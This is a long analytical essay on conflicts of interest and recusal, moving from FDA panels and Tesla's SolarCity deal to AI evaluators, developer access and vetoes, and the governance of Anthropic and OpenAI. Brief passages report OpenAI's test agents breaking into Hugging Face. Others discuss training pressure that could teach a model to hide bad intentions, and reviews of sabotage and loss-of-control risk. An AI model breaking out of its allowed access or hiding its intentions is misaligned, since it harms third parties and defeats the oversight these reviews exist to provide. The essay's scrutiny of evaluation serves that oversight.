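The results also depend on what counts as a conflict. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found a weak positive relation between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's own narrow measure, and a significant negative one under a broader measure. Expertise predicted votes better than money did. A systematic review, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, calls the evidence on members' votes mixed, which is fair. I think the large effect for members of a sponsor's advisory board is the result most worth acting on, and a rule that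 treated all ties alike would not account for it.

### The loss of expertise

Excluding members with conflicts can also reduce a panel's expertise. An earlier version of the same research, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, found that average expertise on the panels dropped sharply after an act of Congress effectively excluded members with financial conflicts. A panel that considered whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart met without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict.

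Better recruitment can reduce this drawback. In the study by Lurie and colleagues, 7 of the 16 committees kept their conflict rates at or below 20%, while the committee on anaesthetics had a rate of 51%. Some specialties may have fewer independent experts, but a committee that expects a question about the heart can look for a second cardiologist.

When FDA staff find a conflict, the agency can now recuse the member, with or without seeking a replacement, or let the member take part because it needs the expertise or considers the interest too small to matter. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) examined the 17 most recent meetings of the committees that discuss opioids, held between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA invited about 29 members to each. Recusal kept members away 15 times, or about 3% of invitations. The agency granted one waiver for a financial conflict, and seven times it let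 a member take part despite relationships that might make the member look partial.

In this system the agency can overrule a member who thinks her conflict is trivial, which is an advantage over leaving the decision to her. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the agency makes these decisions. More than 13 years after a law required the FDA to issue guidance on how it makes them, it had not finalised any.

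### Tesla's purchase of SolarCity

The American carmaker Tesla's takeover of SolarCity is a useful case of partial recusal because a company can test a price against a market. In 2016 Tesla agreed to buy SolarCity, which installed solar panels, for about $2.6 billion in Tesla shares. Elon Musk was Tesla's chief executive, chaired both companies and owned about 22% of each. Two of his cousins ran SolarCity. Tesla shareholders sued, claiming that Musk had made Tesla rescue a company that was running out of cash.

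Musk stayed out of the board's votes on the offer and the final terms, and out of some of its discussions. But he had brought the idea to the board, and he raised it again after the directors put it off. He also discussed the deal with Tesla's managers and with the bankers advising the board, and promoted it in public before shareholders voted.

Another director, Antonio Gracias, also sat on SolarCity's board and stepped aside too, which left five of Tesla's seven directors. Three of those five, a majority, had their own ties to SolarCity. Musk's brother Kimbal owned SolarCity shares, Brad Buss had been the company's chief financial officer until earlier that year, and Steve Jurvetson's venture capital firm had invested in it. The board never set up a committee of independent directors to handle the purchase.

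The other directors settled for $60 million, which insurers paid, and Musk went to trial alone. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law, ruled for him in April 2022. The court assumed, without deciding, that he controlled Tesla, so he had to prove that the deal was entirely fair to Tesla's shareholders in both process and price.

The court found that Musk had been more involved in the process than someone with his conflict should have been, and that the board had not fully dealt with the other directors' conflicts. However, it also found that the board had examined the deal seriously. Robyn Denholm, a director without ties to SolarCity, led much of the work. After the bankers reported on SolarCity's shortage of cash, the board lowered its offer from 0.122–0.131 Tesla shares per SolarCity share to 0.110, a cut of 10% to 16%. Shareholders unconnected with the deal also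 approved it by a large majority. The court concluded that Tesla had paid a fair price.

The shareholders appealed, arguing among other things that the court had allowed a fair price to make up for a flawed process. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the judgment in June 2023, holding that the lower court had considered both price and process and that the evidence supported its findings.

Musk's defenders can reasonably say that his partial recusal did no harm, since the remaining directors bargained the price down. But the court could reach that conclusion only after years of litigation and an eleven-day trial with expert evidence on what SolarCity was worth. It also observed that Musk could probably have avoided the litigation by following ordinary good practice for conflicted deals. An independent committee would have cost Tesla far less than the litigation did.

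The result is even less reassuring for the choice of an auditor or evaluator. SolarCity's shares traded on a stock exchange, so the court could compare what Tesla paid with a market price. An evaluator's thoroughness has no market price, and a lenient report may look the same as an honest report on a sound product. Outsiders who can't check the outcome have to rely much more on how the choice was made.

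### When stepping aside is enough

When a selector steps aside, the recusal can work well if the people who remain have no ties to the candidates, like the physician's colleagues in the Washington State example. But when Musk left the SolarCity decision to the rest of the board, most of those members had an interest in SolarCity or a close connection to it.

Some ties are also easy to miss. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) points out that the FDA has paid less attention to the patient and consumer representatives on its panels, some of whom have ties to groups that drug companies fund. A panel could recuse every scientist with a consulting contract and still have members whose organisations depend on industry funding.

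Members without ties also need some information from people who have no stake in the decision. FDA panels hear from the company and from members of the public, many of whom have ties as well. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 instances of a sponsor flying a speaker to a meeting. The systematic review reports that speakers with financial conflicts were consistently more likely to testify in favour of a product (odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1). The FDA recused one panel member because he had invented a competing product. He disclosed this conflict, but his colleagues still heard his case because he spoke in the public part of the same meeting. Tesla's directors were better off in this respect because their bankers examined SolarCity's finances, although Musk was talking to the bankers too.

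The recused person must also not control which matters the others get to decide. The FDA is not a conflicted member, but its use of advisory panels shows how much this power can matter, because recusal rules have no effect on drugs that never go before a panel. About half of new drugs went before a panel in 2010, but only 6% did in 2021, according to research that Joseph Daval presented at a conference covered by AJMC.

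A member of a selection committee who has a conflict of interest can influence the choice even if she doesn't vote. Suppose twelve firms apply for an audit, and she draws up a shortlist of three before leaving the room. If she left out the firms most likely to find fault, the committee will appoint a lenient auditor, even if her colleagues are independent and well informed and choose the best of the three. To prevent this, she would have to step aside before anyone drew up the shortlist. If she had already drawn it up, someone without a conflict would have to review all twelve applications again.

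## Funding, access and staff ties of AI evaluators

AI developers usually choose the outside evaluators of their unreleased models, because only they can give access to those models. Evaluators have therefore had to write their own rules on conflicts of interest. Two of the best known, METR and Apollo Research, disagree about whether to accept payment from developers.

### Two policies on money

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and reviews developers' arguments about their safety. It relies mostly on donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", meaning employees of companies that build the most advanced models. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, and the European AI Office pays it a small amount for technical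 help. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

METR's rule on employees used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder Elizabeth Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, and would keep such gifts below half of its funding. Half is a lot compared with the accountants' 15% threshold for a listed client, and employees who own shares in their company have much the same interest in a favourable report as the company does. But a hundred separate donors can't threaten to leave together as easily as one client can. The present ban avoids the question, and the words "at the direction of" also cover an employee who asks a charitable fund to send the money.

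As worded, though, the ban doesn't cover an investor in a developer, or a former employee who kept her shares. Both ought to fall under METR's broader commitment to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any that remain in its reports on companies.

Donors can also distort a judgement in the other direction. Many people presumably give to METR because they fear that humanity will lose control of AI, a possibility that METR says motivates its work. A long run of reassuring reports might disappoint them. METR's reviews of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show no obvious sign of this pressure. In October 2025 and again in May 2026, METR agreed with the company that the risk under review was low or very low.

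Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lists the limits it sets on this:

- It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome.
- It refuses other grants or investments from any organisation that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
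- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.
- It recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation from that evaluation.

Apollo's second rule is about organisations, so it doesn't mention a personal gift from a developer's chief scientist, which METR would have to turn down. METR's ban on company money is also wider because it includes evaluation fees.

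Some evaluators have investors as well as clients. Irregular, which tests the security of AI models, announced $80 million of venture capital in September 2025, in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia had already invested in OpenAI, whose models Irregular had helped to test. If a harsh report hurt OpenAI's business, Sequoia could lose money. Recusing a member of Irregular's staff would not remove that tie, because Sequoia invested in the company itself.

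### The argument for charging

Apollo wants evaluation to develop like larger, well-established industries, in which people expect to pay for an assessment. It regards payment by the client as temporary, until the field reaches "an ideal state where other mechanisms may be promising".

Apollo leaves out some of the case for this. In Gujarat, where factories paid less for an audit than a proper one cost, some auditors probably skipped the measurements. An AI evaluator that works for free has to cover all its costs from other sources. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree, because AI companies were offering such high pay to the people METR wanted to hire. METR has since raised a great deal of money, but there may not be enough philanthropic money for ten organisations of its size.

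If a developer pays an evaluator $500,000 for three months of testing, outsiders can compare the price with the work. A $500,000 grant for "general research" would be harder to interpret, and the evaluator might feel that it owed the developer something in return. Apollo's ban on such grants is therefore an important part of its policy.

The main argument against charging developers is that evaluators may be lenient to win repeat business. Apollo's rule on outcomes, like the accountants' ban on result-based fees, covers only the current contract. The Gujarat auditors were more lenient towards plants that had chosen and paid them.

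The small number of customers makes this worse. METR has worked on pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If an evaluator earned all its income in equal parts from those five companies, each would provide 20%, above the accountants' 15% threshold. It would need at least seven equal clients to bring each one's share below the threshold. "Fair market value" is also unclear with so few buyers, since the companies under evaluation more or less make up the market.

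Paying evaluators centrally and assigning them at random, as in Gujarat, would address both sides' concerns. But an evaluator can't set up such a system alone, and Apollo can fairly argue, as the accountants did, that refusing fees might only lead to fewer evaluations. That is a good reason to accept the fees for now, but it doesn't make a paid evaluator's report any more independent.

### Free access is also worth something

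METR has no fee to lose, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers for its evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers normally charge customers by the token. Barnes reported that several companies gave METR free access for research even when it was not evaluating anything for them. She listed this access among the reasons METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

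This access is of two different kinds, and the first is the use of models that any customer can buy. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator $3 million worth of free tokens a year, and the evaluator raises $40 million a year from donors. If the developer withdrew the tokens, the evaluator could pay the ordinary price and carry on with a somewhat smaller budget. Paying from the start would be a cheap way to remove one reason to doubt the evaluator's independence, although some donors might not like their gifts going to AI companies.

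The other is access to unreleased models and internal documents, which evaluators cannot get by raising more money. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments, the latest from September 2026, and marks each one as a "Partnership" or as having "No company involvement". Nineteen are partnerships. The other three are about DeepSeek and Qwen models, which their Chinese developers had released for anyone to download. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can prevent an evaluation before release by refusing access.

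A developer can also get a poor evaluation from unbiased testers by limiting their access, since they can report only on what they were able to test. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it let the team that later became METR test early versions. The team did not get the final version, which had improved in relevant ways, and could not train the model further to see what more it might do.

In the formula from the Gujarat discussion, *V* is the value of future work. For an evaluator that charges nothing, most of that value is access. Access might matter more to METR than a fee does to a commercial firm, because the firm can sell its services in another industry, while METR exists to study models that a few companies control.

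In at least one case, criticizing a developer did not end METR's access. In May 2026, METR published a review that called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. According to METR's *Updates*, it later evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report. However, METR had agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in May, so the episode doesn't show how a developer would treat an evaluator that called its model too dangerous to release.

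Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, risk reports and monitoring. This work gives its staff knowledge of the company that a newcomer would lack, but it also creates what accountants call a familiarity threat. Rotating the people on each review would help with friendships between reviewers and Anthropic's staff, though everyone at METR would still know that the organisation needed Anthropic's cooperation for the next review.

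### Relying on the developer's answers

An evaluator with access to a developer's systems still depends on the developer to tell it what to look at. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes this dependence in an unusually frank appendix. METR was reviewing Anthropic's argument that certain Claude models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work.

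METR sent Anthropic a list of the assumptions behind its assessment and asked it to confirm each one. Anthropic filled in the list, but METR could not publish the answers. To check for misrepresentation, METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat system and also let METR approach other employees privately. By the time the review came out, METR had managed to interview only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's.

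One interview is very little, and volunteers are perhaps not the employees most likely to contradict their employer. But METR's questions did lead Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the reasoning the model writes out before it responds. This mattered because such pressure could teach a model to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

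The correction reflects well on both organisations, but Anthropic had to find the error in its own records. METR also could not directly verify the figures Anthropic gave it for an estimate of how much computing power had gone into Anthropic's models. METR needed, and received, Anthropic's permission to talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about what Apollo had seen when it tested an early version of one of the models.

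Something similar happened in the May 2026 review. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 of its own staff, that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable one, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR could object only because Anthropic had told it about the missing response in their correspondence.

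METR made some of its criticisms without inside help. On the most important question, whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, the most reassuring answer staff could choose was a chance of less than 50%. That could mean 1% or 49%, so it can hardly establish that a risk is very low. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

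Recusal would not change any of this, because an entirely new METR review team would still have sent its questions to the same company.

### Who can stop a report

The appendix to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes two powers Anthropic had over the text. Anthropic could remove sensitive information under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and METR could say publicly if it had done so. Anthropic also had a general veto over publication, because the review process was still a pilot. It removed nothing and did not use the veto. METR wants to move towards agreements that let developers redact text but not veto publication.

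Six months earlier, Anthropic had reviewed METR's text before publication under the same kind of agreement, but the arrangement was less explicit. METR relied on an informal understanding that the review was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve conclusions. METR reported that Anthropic made no changes and that the review had not led it to change its conclusions or tone.

A developer's veto over publication can influence a review even if it is never used, because the reviewer may tone down a paragraph so that the rest will appear, without either side mentioning the veto. The veto could also distort the public record even if reviewers wrote exactly what they thought. Suppose evaluators complete ten reviews, four of them harsh, and developers block two of the harsh ones. The public would see eight reviews, of which 25% are harsh, although 40% of all the completed reviews were.

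METR's agreement for the 2026 review included a useful protection against a veto by Anthropic. METR was free to say throughout the process that it was reviewing the report. If the review had never appeared, people would have noticed and asked why, which would have caused Anthropic some embarrassment.

METR also published both its original review and an updated one that took account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so readers can see which criticisms were removed and why. That was harder with the 2025 review. An earlier version contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version contained 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR explained that Anthropic had addressed many of its points by revising the risk report, which is a good outcome. But outsiders would see the same drop if the reviewer had given in, and publishing both versions is the easiest way to let them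 tell the difference.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, had weaker terms. METR's *Why donate?* describes it as a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside the leading companies might act outside human control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. A company could withdraw without the public finding out, and the participants approved which of their non-public evidence could be published.

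Letting companies withdraw from a study without disclosure removes the protection that METR had in its review of Anthropic. If six companies join and the two with the worst findings drop out, readers see results for only four and may think the industry is in better shape than it is. Outsiders cannot rule this out for a report produced on these terms. Company control over non-public evidence is a milder problem, since companies have real secrets to protect, but a developer could approve the reassuring facts and withhold the unfavorable ones.

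METR's best defence is that it can't compel anyone to take part, and these terms brought four rivals into a single assessment. That seems a reasonable compromise for a pilot, but it would be a bad model for a permanent system. A study could at least announce the participants at the start, so everyone could see who left.

### Investigating the company that lets you in

Evaluators depend on the developer in the same way after something has gone wrong, when it has more to hide. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR calls the investigation "independent" in the title and labels it a partnership in its list of assessments. Both descriptions are accurate in a way, because METR took no payment for the work but could do it only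 with OpenAI's cooperation.

Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) cites Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who objected to the limits on the investigation. He said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation in this way. The article concludes that a regulator should have the power to investigate such incidents and to make companies hand over evidence.

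A US senator also asked OpenAI in a letter whether it had restricted any information for what the senator called METR and Redwood's "independent audit" (Capitol Releases, 2026). The question shows how much readers of the investigation had to take on trust, but it is not evidence that OpenAI restricted anything.

METR has asked for more than it got from voluntary cooperation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the worst incidents, with broad access, including running the models involved and analysing their training data. A legal duty to provide that access would be much better than an invitation, because investigators would not need to worry about being invited back.

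### Shares and future jobs

Apollo's rule on recusing staff with a financial interest is strong as long as few staff hold shares. If eight of the twelve people on a project held shares in the developer, Apollo would have to turn down the work, bring in other people or ask the eight to sell.

The rule also depends on what Apollo considers a financial interest. A staff member might own no shares in a developer but be married to one of its engineers, who owns many. The accountants' code explicitly covers spouses, and an evaluator that adopted those rules would avoid some difficult conversations about such cases.

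Future jobs are a harder problem. Barnes wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for AI developers, and that it competes directly with those developers. Staff can also leave evaluators to work for developers. A researcher who writes a careful but friendly review of a developer may be influenced, perhaps without noticing, by where she would like to work later.

An evaluator could easily adopt the accountants' rule that staff must report job negotiations with a client. The rule would cover a researcher who has an interview scheduled, but not one who merely hopes for an offer, which might describe nearly everyone in a field this small. A waiting period before staff could join a company they had evaluated would apply to both. But it would also make evaluators less attractive employers when they already struggle to match developers' pay, so the most they could impose is probably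 a short wait for people who lead evaluations.

The table shows how far recusing one person gets with each of these ties.

| Tie | Does recusing one person remove it? | What would do more |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation fees | No | Payment from a pool, with someone else assigning the evaluator |
| Free use of public models | No | Paying the ordinary price |
| Access to unreleased models | No | A legal duty to grant access |
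| Information from the developer | No | Power to demand documents and choose whom to interview |
| Approval of publication | No | Redaction of secrets only, with every cut marked |
| Staff shares | Yes, if few people hold them | Requiring staff to sell |
| A job offer under discussion | Yes | A waiting period as well |
| General hope of a job | No | A waiting period |

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

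A developer can also pay for the test itself. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, released FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems that serves as a benchmark, or standard test, for comparing AI models. The next month OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support for the benchmark only around the time of that announcement. This became a public dispute in January 2025 because some mathematicians who had written problems had not known that OpenAI was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them.

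Nobody showed that OpenAI had broken this agreement. But a company that holds the answers to a test will have trouble persuading people that it earned its score, and outsiders cannot check a verbal promise. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors earlier.

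Epoch promised to give contributors clearer information about funding and access at the start of future projects. It also arranged to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to a set of 50 problems. The second change is more valuable because it lets Epoch check whether a model does suspiciously better on problems whose answers its developer has seen.

With only 50 problems, though, the check can detect only a fairly large difference. Suppose a model solves 25% of 250 problems whose solutions the developer holds. If the two sets are equally hard and the developer has been honest, the model should also solve about 25% of the 50 others, but the gap between the two scores has a standard error of

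√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.067

or about 7 percentage points. A gap needs to be roughly twice that size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A model that scored 25% on one set and 18% on the other might just have been unlucky, while a score of 8% on the held-back problems would be hard to explain innocently.

Recusing an Epoch researcher would not have helped here, because OpenAI would still have had the solutions and the contract would still have kept OpenAI's funding secret. Disclosure would have helped the mathematicians decide whether to contribute, but Epoch had agreed not to disclose.

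Epoch AI now publishes a list, *Funders*, of donations of $70,000 or more. It includes a $70,000 donation for FrontierMath in March 2025 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The same funder gave Epoch $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, so readers can see that Epoch depends heavily on it.

An evaluator's contracts can limit how complete such lists are. METR also keeps some information about its relationships confidential, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts matters including its access to models, its relationships with AI companies and its funding into six levels of confidentiality. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a developer may not want rivals to know that it has a new model ready for testing. But an evaluator can refuse any contract that stops it from naming its funders. If Epoch had done so, the mathematicians could have known about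 OpenAI's funding before they wrote any problems.

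## Board seats that link AI developers, funders and evaluators

Funders and evaluators can be linked to a developer through a seat on its board, or on the body that picks the board, and a list of funders does not show these links. Three such arrangements are well documented in public sources: the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors, OpenAI's safety committee, and a 2017 grant that came with a seat on OpenAI's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano appears in all three. In 2024 he resigned from one position before taking another that conflicted with it, but in 2026 he kept both positions and promised to recuse himself.

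### Who chooses Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against the stockholders' financial interests. The law gives the public no way to make them do so, so Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They have no financial stake in the company, and Quartz (2026) reports that they are paid only for their time and service.

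Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When the national security expert Richard Fontaine joined, Anthropic described the procedure slightly differently, saying that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". This could mean that trustees merely inform Anthropic of their choice, or that Anthropic has something close to a veto.

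Even so, this arrangement is better than the hypothetical one where a panel member needed the developer's consent for a second term, because the other trustees, not Anthropic, decide whether to renew a trustee. The company's original choices also matter less each year, since only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains from the first five trustees. Two others had finished their terms by January 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined. In July the Trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, which brought the number of trustees to four, according to Quartz. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the intended number is still five, citing the company's revised prospectus.

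The Trust's appointees include Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, made up the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed to go public in autumn 2026. By then the Trust could elect and remove a majority of directors. It can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would have to appoint directors willing to do so.

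The Trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. If the committee also suggests candidates for the Trust's seats, she will help write the shortlist.

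A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the share filing, objected that the details were secret and that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying that the Trust is an experiment and needs a way to correct mistakes, and that the required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power. That is reasonable for a new institution, but trustees still have to consider how far they can go before stockholders change the Trust's powers.

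### Two trustees who resigned

Two of the first five trustees had positions that could easily conflict with the job. Jason Matheny was chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a public policy research organisation. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team became METR.

Matheny left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in December 2023 "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated AI models. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes both explanations, and neither mentions an earlier attempt at recusal. The word "preempt" suggests that Matheny resigned before any particular conflict arose.

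Recusal at the Trust would have been pointless for either man, because all of its business concerns Anthropic. Matheny could instead have stayed out of RAND's work on AI policy, but the people doing that work would still have reported to him. If RAND had then published a paper against strict licensing of AI models, readers would have had reason to wonder whether his position at the Trust had influenced it, however good the paper was.

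Before he joined the government, Christiano could have stayed out of any ARC tests of Anthropic's models. The testers would still have known that ARC's founder helped to choose the directors of the company they were testing. When a partner in an accounting firm is a director of an audit client, accountants treat that similar tie as a problem for the whole firm. The comparison isn't exact, because a trustee elects directors but does not run the company. By December 2023, METR, which now relies mostly on donations, was becoming a nonprofit separate from ARC, and that weakened the tie more than any abstention could have.

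The government job made the conflict much more direct, since Christiano would have been electing the board of Anthropic, whose models his institute might test. If he had kept his seat on the Trust and recused himself from all matters involving Anthropic, he could not have worked on one of the leading developers as the institute's head of AI safety. By resigning, he gave up a part-time position, and anyone could confirm his departure by checking the list of trustees.

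### A committee chair without a vote at the company

OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for the company it controls, which builds and sells the models. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set terms for OpenAI's restructuring, only the nonprofit's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

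Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the company's. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and receives the information its directors regularly get and anything else they are given about safety and security.

This differs from abstaining because Kolter has no vote at the company to use later. If his committee delays a model, he is not overruling a plan he helped the company's board approve, so he avoids what accountants call a self-review threat. However, he can't vote against a budget or launch date that will later put pressure on his committee. Despite his right to information, executives who keep a problem from the company's directors may also keep it from him.

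In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. He later testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He also said that its requests for information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging. I agree, although it is hard to judge how much the delays achieved without knowing which models they affected or why.

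The group is more worried about the attack on Hugging Face. It could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain OpenAI's models. It found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had its own staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that the state's attorney general alleged the company put growth ahead of safety. No court has tested that claim yet.

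The same month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company's decisions about whether a model is safe enough for the next stage "may be reviewed" by an internal advisory group and overseen by Kolter's committee. The word "may" means that some decisions might never reach the committee, just as many new drugs never reach the FDA's panels.

### Who can remove the chair

The memorandum names Kolter as chair but contains no procedure for removing him. OpenAI must notify California before making material changes to the committee's authority, but replacing the chair might not count as one. Delaware is entitled to notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include replacing the chair, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Boards usually choose the members of their own committees, so the nonprofit's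 directors can presumably replace him.

Most directors of the OpenAI nonprofit also sit on the company's board. A commenter under *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* counted nine people on both boards in September 2026, including Altman. Kolter and Christiano, who had just joined, were the only two who sat only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain notes that David Vélez and Robin Vince, two of the nine, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

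Suppose Kolter's committee blocks a profitable model and somebody proposes a new chair. The table uses the commenter's count.

| Who abstains | Directors voting | Of these, also on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11 | 9 |
| Altman | 10 | 8 |
| Altman, Vélez and Vince | 8 | 6 |
| Everyone on both boards | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, the two remaining voters are Kolter and Christiano, so Kolter would be voting on his own position. If he abstained too, Christiano would decide alone, assuming one director could form a quorum. Abstention can't work when almost every director has the same tie, so the nonprofit needs more directors who have no seat at the company.

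Delaware required at least two nonprofit-only directors, including Kolter, within a year of the restructuring, and Christiano's appointment satisfied this. California required one "current" director besides the chair to be nonprofit-only. "Current" might mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025, or it could mean anyone serving at the deadline, which would include Christiano. On either reading, people with seats on both boards keep a large majority.

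These people wouldn't necessarily vote to remove Kolter. The company's charter requires its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' profits, on safety and security issues, so on paper their duties on the two boards match. Directors who sit on both also know more about the business than outsiders would. OpenAI has to train them each year in their separate duties, although its own compliance chief provides the training together with outside lawyers. This may make them more careful, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who would be overseeing themselves.

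People without a vote can also force directors out. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. He returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, and two of the three directors who had fired him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. A safety chair who halted an important release could face similar pressure. Abstention rules would not protect the chair, because investors and employees have no board votes to withhold.

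### Christiano's recusal in 2026

Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the safety committee in September 2026, and like Kolter, he is only an observer at the company. He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the institute he joined in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation states that as an adviser there, he will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations.

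The second part of this promise is the more impressive, because if he stayed out of OpenAI's evaluations but still judged its competitors' models, a harsh finding about one of them could help OpenAI. The promise is less clear about general standards. Guidance on how every developer should test its models would affect OpenAI a great deal, but someone would have to decide whether it was "OpenAI-related". When his government colleagues evaluate an OpenAI model, they will also know that one of their advisers helps to oversee the company.

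The recusal also hurts the government, because Christiano can no longer evaluate the most advanced models, which had been part of his work there. Resigning from one position, as he did in 2024, would have been a cleaner solution. The engineering Board that told a licensing official to leave one of her two boards would probably have asked him to choose between his positions.

He also has older ties to OpenAI. From 2017 to 2021 he led its alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. In the discussion under *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he wrote that he had no OpenAI shares when he entered government and had none at the time of writing. He also confirmed that he had signed the company's standard agreement for departing staff, which commenters worried restricted criticism of OpenAI. He disputed the legal and practical analysis that one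 of them relied on. If an agreement restricts what a person may say about a company, recusing him from votes doesn't lift the restriction.

Christiano's expertise is a good reason to give him the OpenAI seat, but it doesn't explain why he should keep his government position as well. The defence of his appointment is that very few people know as much about the subject. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, said that Christiano's government experience and technical judgement would strengthen the committee's oversight. This argument is stronger for him than for most of the engineers whose firms wanted public contracts, because a town can often find another engineer. A safety committee of part-time directors needs somebody who can tell when a technical explanation is wrong.

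Christiano (2026) criticized OpenAI in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, where he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but warned that the numbers were subjective.

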